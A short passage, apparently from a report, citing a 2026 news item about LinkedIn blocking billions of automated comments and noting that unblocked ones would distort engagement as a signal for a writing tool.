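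Blocking automated comments could make engagement a better signal. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by the end of July, LinkedIn had blocked billions of attempts to post such comments within a few months. Any automated comments that got through would have counted as engagement, and a writing tool could have treated them as interest from readers.
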